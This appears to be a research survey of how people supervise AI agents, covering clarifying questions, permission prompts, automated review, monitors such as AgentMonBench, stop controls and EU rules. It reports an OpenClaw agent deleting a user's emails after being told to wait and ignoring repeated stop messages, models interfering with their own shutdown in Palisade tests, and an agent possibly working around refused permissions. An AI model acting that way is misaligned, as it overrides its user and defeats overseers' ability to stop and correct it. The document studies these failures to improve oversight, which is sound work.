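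Training only the layers that controlled the decision to ask worked in all three runs on Qwen. After the same training, another model, Gemma, stopped asking questions altogether and acted on all 100 ambiguous requests. Zavattari and colleagues wrote two rules in advance to predict which method would suit a model, and both failed. A developer who trains an agent on supervisors' complaints about needless questions should therefore also test it on requests where it ought to ask.

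In 45–67% of runs, three models asked a reasonable question, received the answer and asked again because the software hadn't shown them their own earlier question. When the researchers added the question to the record, the repetition stopped in both models they retested. The saved state of a deferred decision should therefore include the question as well as the answer.

### Assumptions that nobody heard about

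Coding agents often have the opposite fault. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 descriptions of software problems, leaving out important details. A second language model had the full descriptions and answered the agents' questions. The agents almost never asked any unless explicitly encouraged to. When required to ask, they solved up to 74% more problems.

In a separate test, the agents received a mix of full and shortened descriptions. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 requests, 50 of which lack necessary information, the same share of problem cases as in the decision model.

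| Model and instruction | Clear requests with a needless question | Unclear requests with no question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 76 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 29 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told to check that nothing is missing | 228 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to check that nothing is missing | 903 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any of the instructions | 0 | 50 |

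Llama and Qwen made opposite errors, but neither could tell clear requests from unclear ones. Stronger encouragement to ask helped Claude Sonnet 4 in both respects, but it made Deepseek-v2 ask less often when it needed to. The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. That seems a good habit for any agent, since it spares the supervisor questions the agent could answer from the code.

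These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer agents have had similar trouble. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that agents passed 75–89% of tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. Training one model with a score that rewarded useful questions and penalized needless ones improved both its questions and its results.

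*CONTRA* (2026) has a coding agent first look for many possible questions and then discard the unnecessary ones. With the same underlying model, the agent found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did and better balanced missed questions against needless ones.

An agent can ask the right question and still not get the information it needs. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested agents on planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in 79 sessions with 19 people. After an incorrect plan, 43% of people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Tests with simulated users, including *Ambig-SWE*, may therefore overstate how much asking helps.

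When an agent makes a choice without asking, a separate monitor may still find it and bring it to the supervisor. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test such monitors. It has three parts, each with 100 cases:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a task description. The monitor has to find where the code settles a matter that the description no longer mentions, such as how to score unanswered questions.
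- **SilentSwap** changes what the code does while its existing tests still pass, for instance by accepting answers that are similar to the right one instead of identical.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the choice that the user was about to object to.

Human reviewers checked the reference answers. On FeedbackTrace, the eight models tested as monitors pointed to at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34–55% of cases. When the researchers organized each record into a map of what the agent did and why, the range rose to 37–61%. For three of the models, the average without the map fell from 67% on short records to 42% on long ones. Supervisors most need a monitor for long runs, because those are the hardest to read in full.

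Sun and colleagues also connected their monitor to Codex for five research tasks. In one, the plan called for both accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases found) but didn't give either priority. With the monitor, Codex asked the user which to prioritize, and the user chose accuracy. Without the monitor, Codex didn't disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. The researchers chose the tasks to illustrate known problems, so the results don't show how often the monitor would help in ordinary work. FeedbackTrace also contains only choices that users eventually noticed, and the ones users never notice may be harder for a monitor to detect too.

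### When people and models step in

A supervisor who isn't sure whether something is wrong can also wait for more evidence. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, compared how long people and language models wait before helping. A small language model played a student, and its reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time. The helper could interrupt once with a message. On 30 brain teasers, 25 people and four models behaved quite differently:

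| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which they stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they did | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that redirected the student from a bad path | 30% | 21% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5% | 14% |

Redirection was the most common kind of help from people. The models restated the problem in a new way slightly more often than they redirected, but they redirected most often when they could read all of the student's reasoning first. Redirection never made up a majority of either group's messages.

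Across brain teasers, mathematics and debugging, models that saw all of the reasoning stepped in on 54% of problems instead of 90%. Their messages produced a net gain of 30 correct answers per 100 interventions instead of 20. But these models also knew whether the student's final answer was right, which a supervisor usually doesn't, so waiting may explain only part of the difference. Waiting also did no harm in this experiment, because a student who pursues a bad idea only produces more text. But an agent can send an email while its supervisor waits, so waiting is safe only if the harness holds consequential actions.

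The study was about teaching, and people may have held back to let the student learn. A supervisor who wants a finished task has less reason to hold back. Even so, developers who use a model to watch an agent should measure how often the model interrupts work that would have turned out well.

### Supervisors who can't pass a decision on

Neither these tests nor the experiments on approval screens and standing rules let human supervisors pass a decision to someone else. In the experiments, people who were unsure had to approve or refuse. So nobody knows how often supervisors would pass decisions on, whether they would choose the right cases, or how much work would build up for the people who received them.

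A first experiment could show two groups the same proposed actions and give one group a button that sends a proposal to a colleague who knows the client. The researchers would need to count both the supervisor's and the colleague's errors and measure how long the agent waits. The colleague might assume that the supervisor had already checked the proposal and approve it without reading, so that the two of them would catch no more errors than one person would. The researchers should also leave some requests unanswered to test whether the default is safe. A company could run a small version on its own approval queue by adding known bad requests, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends as a way to test reviewers.

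## Usage records and interviews from real deployments

Unlike most participants in experiments, people who supervise an agent on their own work have something to lose, and they can change the settings when the prompts get tiresome. Anthropic collected the largest set of records on what they do from its own product, Claude Code. These records show what people clicked, but rarely whether it was the right choice.

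### Approved commands and rejected plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In March, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% for permission prompts, and it hasn't explained the rise.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. A perfect supervisor would approve 95% of proposals if 5% were wrong, as in the decision model above, and 99% if 1% were wrong. In the second case, Claude Code's users would be refusing too often. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, though it suspects that many people approve by reflex. The trial in which testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands is better evidence of that reflex, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

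People reject plans 13 times as often as commands, and fatigue may be part of the reason. Plans presumably arrive less often, so people may be fresher when they read one. In the trial, testers caught dangerous commands a little over three times as often early in a session as after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue on that scale would explain only part of the gap between plans and commands.

Plans may also give people more to object to. Suppose plans and commands were equally likely to be bad, and people never rejected a good one. Then at least 39% of commands would have to be bad, with people catching at most one in 13 of them, which is hard to believe of routine commands. A plan, however, contains many decisions. If a person objects to any one decision 3% of the time and rejects the plan when they object to anything in it, the chance of rejecting a plan with n decisions is

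1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 decisions, that comes to 39%. If people's objections to different decisions are independent, they could therefore be reading plans no more carefully than commands and still produce Anthropic's figures.

Some evidence suggests that plans are easier to judge. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, several of whom checked the agent's plan instead of its work because reading code took much longer. They also wanted to settle the design early, when changes take less work. But a plan that is easy to read can still mislead people, as happened with those who accepted Magentic-UI's wrong answers because its steps looked sensible.

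Rejecting a plan may also be a weaker objection than rejecting a command. The developers described going through several drafts with the agent, so some of the 39% are probably requests for another draft, which is a form of redirection. Anthropic's figures can't separate these explanations. An experiment could better separate them by planting the same mistake in a plan for some people and in a command for others, at the same point in a session.

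### Rules and settings that skip the prompts

Many users have stopped answering some or all of the prompts. Anthropic's August figures include three kinds of workaround:

| Workaround | How common |
|---|---|
| Wrote their own rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Have turned permission checks off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
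| Started with permission checks off | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share with a self-written rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. An agent with permission to run Python can write a script that deletes files or sends email, so allowing an interpreter permits nearly as much as allowing any shell command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Almost half of users have such a broad rule in the first case, and about a quarter do in the second.

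Yan's participants rarely chose "allow", but they wrote their rules before the agent had ever interrupted them. A programmer who has just approved the same test command for the twentieth time may be more willing to choose "allow".

Some people who skip the checks run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, so skipping them isn't always reckless. But it does mean that the 97% figure covers only the prompts people still see, and the users who found prompts most annoying contribute the fewest of those.

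### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred under manual approval and under automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

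Harm of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with automated review. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each group had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm, and the systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 1,000 automated sessions in total and 381 manual ones, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two arrangements were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either group.

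Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses automated review but checks each tool call himself when the agent works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, which biases the comparison against manual approval. The comparison could also be biased against automated review, because automated sessions tend to run longer without a pause and give the agent more chances to do damage.

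If the grader is a model, it may overlook the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer. It would then miss harmful actions that the reviewer let through, making automated review look safer than it is.

The comparison is therefore consistent with automated review preventing harm, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic could test this by giving the new default to a random half of accounts and grading a random sample of all their sessions.

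### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users let agents do more without approval, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) counts interruptions by turn, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions all run without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
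| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users check each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so everyone started with the cautious setting. The users in this analysis had all signed up after September 19, 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions by February were averaging about five a day, and people who gave up on the tool early were not among them.

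The reasons people interrupt agents are the best available evidence of which instructions they want besides approve and deny. Anthropic had Claude group a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The table's last column matches each reason to the closest of the ten instructions described at the start.

| Why the user interrupted | Share | Closest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| To add missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Redirect |
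| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Pause or terminate |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Terminate |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | Take over |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Redirect |

At least 37% of interruptions were attempts to redirect the agent. A supervisor who presses the stop key may therefore want any of four things, and the agent can tell which only from what the supervisor types next.

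Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to clarify a vague request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

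*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The study collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work publicly. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These developers are early adopters, and their sessions date from 2026, while Anthropic's data start in late 2025. The two studies may also have counted questions differently. It is not yet clear whether the agent or the person stops the work more often.

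Baumann and colleagues also counted corrections made after the agent had finished a turn, which Anthropic's interruption rate leaves out. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. So most redirection in these sessions came after the agent had acted. That is usually fine for code, because the developer can restore an earlier version, but a correction can't undo an email already sent to a client's mailing list.

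Frequent corrections also didn't keep out security flaws. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they shared the writing. Yet code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 detectable vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared code and 0.12 for code people wrote themselves. The projects also differed, so the smaller human contribution may not fully explain the gap. Users may have missed the flaws because people correct problems they can see, and a program with a security flaw usually runs normally.

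Anthropic argues from its February results that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Its records show that people intervene, but not that they do so in time. One possible compromise is to require approval only before irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In the same study, Claude judged only 0.8% of almost a million sampled tool calls by customers' own agents to be irreversible. At that rate, a harness would produce eight prompts per 1,000 calls, few enough for a supervisor to read properly, provided the software could recognize the irreversible calls.

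### What developers say they do

Interviews can explain some of these clicks. Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted the work of their 17 developers into four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control**: setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
- **Co-planning**: drafting the plan with the agent, splitting the task into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines of code for it.
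- **Real-time monitoring**: watching the agent work and stepping in.
- **Post hoc review**: checking and repairing the result.

The developers talked most about review and rarely monitored an agent while it worked. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's description of experienced users, who watch and interrupt. But these interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

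Some supervisors had tried redirecting an agent mid-run and given up. One said that even with the right context it "doesn't get back on track", so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. Another complained about having to review everything after each fix because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. In the decision model, that second review is part of c, the cost of a correction, and it could easily take longer than writing the correction. Newer agents probably follow corrections better, but the supervisor still has to check what else changed.

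The developers also saved time by treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming summaries for anything odd, and trusting the agent most in areas they knew least about. One shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before.

A newer study looks at the permission prompts themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

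| What they said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |

People tend to overstate how careful they are, so they are probably less careful than they reported. In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, far more than one would expect from the earlier interviews. But that figure is the share of people who ever intervene, so it isn't directly comparable with the Claude Code records, which count how often people do so.

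Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. If the software turned those approvals into a standing rule, as some of the systems described above would, it would keep approving requests that the person had approved only out of fatigue. A safer design would ask the person to confirm the proposed rule separately, when no task is waiting.

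Another interviewee had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable method or worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that supervisors need to be able to deny both single actions ("you may not read my password file") and whole approaches ("don't do anything that needs my password"). Binary approval only lets them deny single actions. For the email agent, denying the whole approach would mean saying "don't send this to anyone outside the project", which would also rule out splitting the mailing list in two or sharing a folder with the same people.

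In the survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted more detailed permissions, which suggests a demand for finer control. Slightly more, 57.9%, wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done.

### Steering an agent before it starts

Researchers from Data & Society, a nonprofit institute, did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where people disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh use "steering" for what people do before a run, not for redirecting an agent that is already working. Steering consists of configuration, which sets boundaries such as which folders the agent can open, and guidance, which explains how to do the task within those boundaries.

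The laboratory was testing whether agents could do ordinary research work, and its members disagreed over how much guidance to give them. The minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while the maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code. The agent had to choose its own method with the minimal prompt, and it did slightly worse in a small trial. The maximal prompt cost more to run, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test.

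Supervisors elsewhere have the same choice without the worry about cheating. They can write only "email the client a summary" and leave the agent to decide who the client is, or they can spell out every address, attachment and phrase and do most of the work themselves.

One of the laboratory's tasks shows why a correct result may not be enough. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

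Reading an agent's full record is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, more than 7,000 words, to answer one geography question. In the laboratory, a researcher used a quick visual check instead. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. However, a labeling error of a single video frame would leave the plot looking normal.

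Passi and Singh argue from cases like these that intervention depends on knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, and having real control over it. Developers often add a pause button first because it is the easiest part to build, but it is of no use to a supervisor who can't tell when to press it. This agrees with the experiments in which better information reduced harmful approvals without any new buttons. The fieldwork covers people testing agents in one laboratory, so it can't show how common such failures are.

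### Whether oversight erodes the overseer

The problem may get worse the longer people supervise agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more steps than a person can follow, so the person falls back on quick approvals. The agent also does the underlying work, so the person gets less practice and becomes worse at recognizing mistakes. Meanwhile, the agent improves until only rare and difficult failures remain, which require the most skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in industrial control rooms.

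Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired person's approval counts as a success. Training could then favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easy to approve without thinking, and the next round of approvals would be even less reliable.

One proposal is to make people work a little harder at the right moments. A supervisor might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or review a finished batch of related actions instead of one prompt at a time. Employers could plant known errors to test attention, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. Monitoring supervisors this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and users may dislike the extra steps.

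They also answer three objections. They respond to the suggestion that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize. They think better explanations won't be enough because a tired person doesn't read them. And they doubt that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, since training on human preferences relies on the same judgment that is deteriorating.

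The evidence for lasting damage is thinner than the argument. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and none of the usage records above follows individual supervisors' ability to catch mistakes over time. The decline within a session in Anthropic's trial could be ordinary tiredness that a night's sleep would cure. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which doesn't look like people becoming passive, though nobody knows whether their interruptions are well judged. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues fit the argument better, because programming skill helped people fix hidden defects and experience with agents did not measurably help. If using agents wears away programming skill, oversight should suffer. (Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, the laboratory study and the interviews with 17 developers, so their agreement isn't independent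 confirmation.)

The best reply is in Anthropic's case for automated review, which argues that if human attention is scarce and declines with use, asking people to approve hundreds of routine commands is a poor use of it. In the trial, the automated check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. It can take over routine approvals so that people can concentrate on the few decisions that need them. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their remedies include automated checks and reserving approval for decisions that require human judgment.

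Some users already divide the work this way. Before Anthropic released its automated review, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built his own version that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He now uses automated review for all his own coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set automated review never to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck works for Anthropic and chose satisfied customers, so these accounts illustrate what is possible but are not evidence of typical results.

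Anthropic calls automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice raises Bainbridge's problem again. In the decision model, automated review with the miss rate Anthropic measured would reduce the share of wrong actions among those that get through from 1 in 20 to fewer than 1 in 100. People who see so few mistakes may find it harder to stay alert for the next one, and may not recognize it if they no longer do the work themselves.

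To test which effect is larger, a company could give some teams automated review and leave others with manual approval for six months. During that time, it could plant serious errors in the changes people still review by hand and compare how many each group catches.

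## Standards, incidents and tests on stopping an agent

When automated review handles routine approvals, supervisors control a running agent mainly by interrupting it. Experienced Claude Code users do this in about 9% of turns. Most interfaces offer one key or button for interrupting, which could carry out any of at least six commands. These commands differ most in what happens to work in progress.

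### Six meanings of "stop"

Suppose the supervisor doesn't notice the email to the client's mailing list until 200 of the 400 messages have gone out. The agent made one call to the email tool with all 400 addresses, and the tool is still sending the messages one at a time. The agent has also started a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work, to invite the same people to a meeting.

| Command | What it does | The 200 messages still to go | What it leaves |
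|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness starts no new calls and keeps the agent's place | They go out, unless the tool checks for a pause between messages | A run that can resume, and perhaps an active sub-agent |
| Cancel the next step | The harness drops the call the agent was about to make | They go out | An agent that picks another step |
| End the run | The agent can't propose anything more | They stop if the tool runs inside the agent's own process, but go out if a mail service already has them | A sub-agent that may carry on alone |
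| Stop sub-agents | The invitations end | They go out | The main agent, still working |
| Revoke credentials | The mail service rejects the agent's password or access token | They stop if the service checks every message, but go out if it checked once at the start | An agent that may still have other accounts |
| Undo | The software reverses earlier effects where it can | It can delete any that are waiting in a queue | 200 delivered messages |

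Only undo applies to actions the agent has already taken. Whether the remaining 200 messages go out depends mostly on how the developer built the email tool. If the harness gives the tool 20 addresses at a time, at most 20 more messages go out before a pause takes effect.

How quickly a supervisor stops an agent matters as much as which command they use. If the agent sends emails at a rate r and the stop takes effect after a delay t, another r × t people receive one. At two emails a second, 120 more people receive one if the supervisor needs a minute to find the right control. Halving the delay would spare 60 of them. Limiting the tool to 20 emails a minute would spare 100 without a faster reaction, though a legitimate mailing to 400 people would then take 20 minutes.

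### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, defines "stop" precisely by dividing it into three categories. JVL, a motor manufacturer, lists them in one of its manuals.

A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts at once. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls this uncontrolled, because each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. A machine can also coast after it loses power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while it does.

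The equivalent for an agent is to kill its process and revoke its credentials at the same moment. This needs no cooperation from the agent, but it may leave a file half written, or an order in the database with no record of the payment. A mail service that has already accepted all 400 messages will also keep sending the rest.

A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. A robot arm stays on its path while it slows down. For a software agent sending emails, the harness would block new tool calls and let the current one reach a safe stopping point, such as the end of a message. It would then save the list of people already emailed, end the run and withdraw the agent's access.

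wenglor's *Stop Category* describes the power cut in a category 1 stop as time-delayed, which suggests a deadline for software too. If the email tool hasn't reached a safe break within ten seconds, say, the harness should cut it off anyway. The harness also has to run the countdown, since an agent in charge of its own shutdown could keep finding one more thing to finish.

A category 2 stop is a pause, in which the machine comes to rest under control and the power stays on. According to wenglor, people may use it only to change a machine's operating mode, not to shut the machine down when there is danger. The same restriction would make sense for agents. A supervisor can pause an agent to check who is on a mailing list, but an agent that may be leaking customer data shouldn't keep its passwords while it is paused.

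An immediate cut is better than a controlled stop when a few more seconds of action would do more harm than a half-finished job, as in a data leak. An agent halfway through moving a customer database should probably reach a safe stopping point first, because interrupting it at an arbitrary point could leave both copies incomplete. A supervisor in a hurry may not know which case applies, so a sensible default for a single stop button is a controlled stop with a short deadline.

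The comparison with machines is limited because an agent's effects are spread over other people's systems, where they can continue after the agent has stopped. With a robot arm, most of the danger is over once the arm is still and has no power.

### The EU rule on halting in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains a stop requirement that resembles category 1. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

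The Act doesn't define a safe state, and what counts as one depends on the agent's task. Suppose a company's agent is rejecting job applicants by email and the supervisor stops it halfway. Stopping it prevents more rejections, but half the applicants have already been told they were rejected, and those decisions may have been wrong. A safe state would presumably include a record of who received what and a hold on those decisions until someone has reviewed them, neither of which a button that only kills the process would provide.

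The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use. An agent that emails project summaries would normally fall outside that category, so Article 14 would not require its developer to provide a way to stop it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties of developers of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore describes what developers will have to build, and there is no record yet of regulators enforcing it.

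### The inbox incident

The best-known failure to stop an agent involved Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home and instructing it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and includes a description of her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of which included a comment about trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep.

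An OpenClaw agent deleted emails from the inbox of Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She had to run to the computer and kill the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

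Yue also explained why the first instruction failed. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a long conversation to fit in the model's memory. The shortened record no longer contained her instruction to wait. The test couldn't have revealed this because the conversation never got long enough.

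The three later messages may have failed because they waited in a queue while the agent finished its loop, or because the model received them and carried on. The screenshot fits both explanations. In either case, the remedy is for the software to act on a stop command before the command reaches the model.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent what had happened. It described the events and told her she had a right to be upset. An agent's ability to explain how it broke an instruction is poor evidence that it will follow the next one, especially if the next one is also a sentence in a record that the software may shorten.

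In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan cites the incident to show that an instruction isn't necessarily enforced, and that a person who intervenes after the agent has started may be too late. Yan's software sits between the agent and its tools, and can hold or block a call before it reaches the tool. Compaction wouldn't have affected a rule in this software, such as "ask before deleting", because the rule isn't part of the conversation.

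Even that protection might have missed Yue's agent, which reached her email by running commands in a terminal. Yan's software labels whole tools instead of individual calls, so it might label a terminal as a tool that runs programs, without marking it as a way to delete email. A rule for this agent would have had to cover the terminal as well, or the mail service would have had to refuse deletions.

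### Asking the model to stop and making it stop

From her phone, Yue could try to stop the agent only by asking the model. To stop it regardless of what the model did, she needed the Mac mini's keyboard. The crew at Nagoya similarly needed to disengage the autopilot instead of pushing against it.

A supervisor can stop an agent at four places, each further from the model than the one before:

- **The conversation.** The supervisor writes "stop", and the model decides what to do about it.
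- **The harness.** The software recognizes the command and starts no more tool calls.
- **The operating system.** It kills the process, including the harness.
- **The outside service.** The mail provider or bank refuses further requests from the agent.

A message in the conversation is the most flexible intervention, because the supervisor can add a reason or a new plan, but it is also the only one the model can disregard. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in its tests, even when told to allow it, while other models complied. Theory doesn't guarantee compliance either. In the off-switch game, a theoretical model of whether an agent lets a person switch it off, an agent that is certain what the person wants gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision.

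A supervisor should therefore have both kinds of stop, and the enforced one should work wherever the supervisor is likely to be. If people supervise an agent by phone, a stop that works only at the computer won't protect them unless they can reach the computer in time.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

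"Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that, under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The email agent would therefore have to report that it couldn't send the summary, instead of splitting the blocked mailing list in two. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by.

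The company's chief executive wrote about the enforced kind a month later. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat a model like an employee who has access to important systems and might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He says someone with the right authority must be able to interrupt the model or switch it off at any time, even halfway through its work. He compares this to an emergency brake and wants the controls over a model's access and actions to sit outside the model.

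The two positions fit together. A model that accepts shutdown makes the brake less necessary, and the brake still works if the training fails.

Nadella accepts that models can test and check each other, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model monitoring another. This is a fair objection to relying only on automated review to stop an agent. A classifier that blocks most dangerous commands is useful, but it can misclassify a command, while a switch that withdraws the agent's access works without classifying commands at all. Microsoft sells companies software for managing AI agents, so it would benefit if customers took the advice.

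The essay doesn't explain what should happen to a task that someone stops partway through. Another of Nadella's demands, that every meaningful action leave a tamper-proof record people can read, would help with this. With such a record, the supervisor in the mailing-list example would at least know which 200 people have the summary.

### Repairing what a stop leaves behind

Knowing who received the email still leaves the question of what to do about it. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how an agent should repair harm it has already caused. They began by asking 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their preferences. From the explanations they drew up eight qualities of a good plan:

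- how thoroughly it deals with the harm
- how closely it sticks to the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
- how well it prevents a repeat
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it keeps people informed
- how far it respects the user's choices

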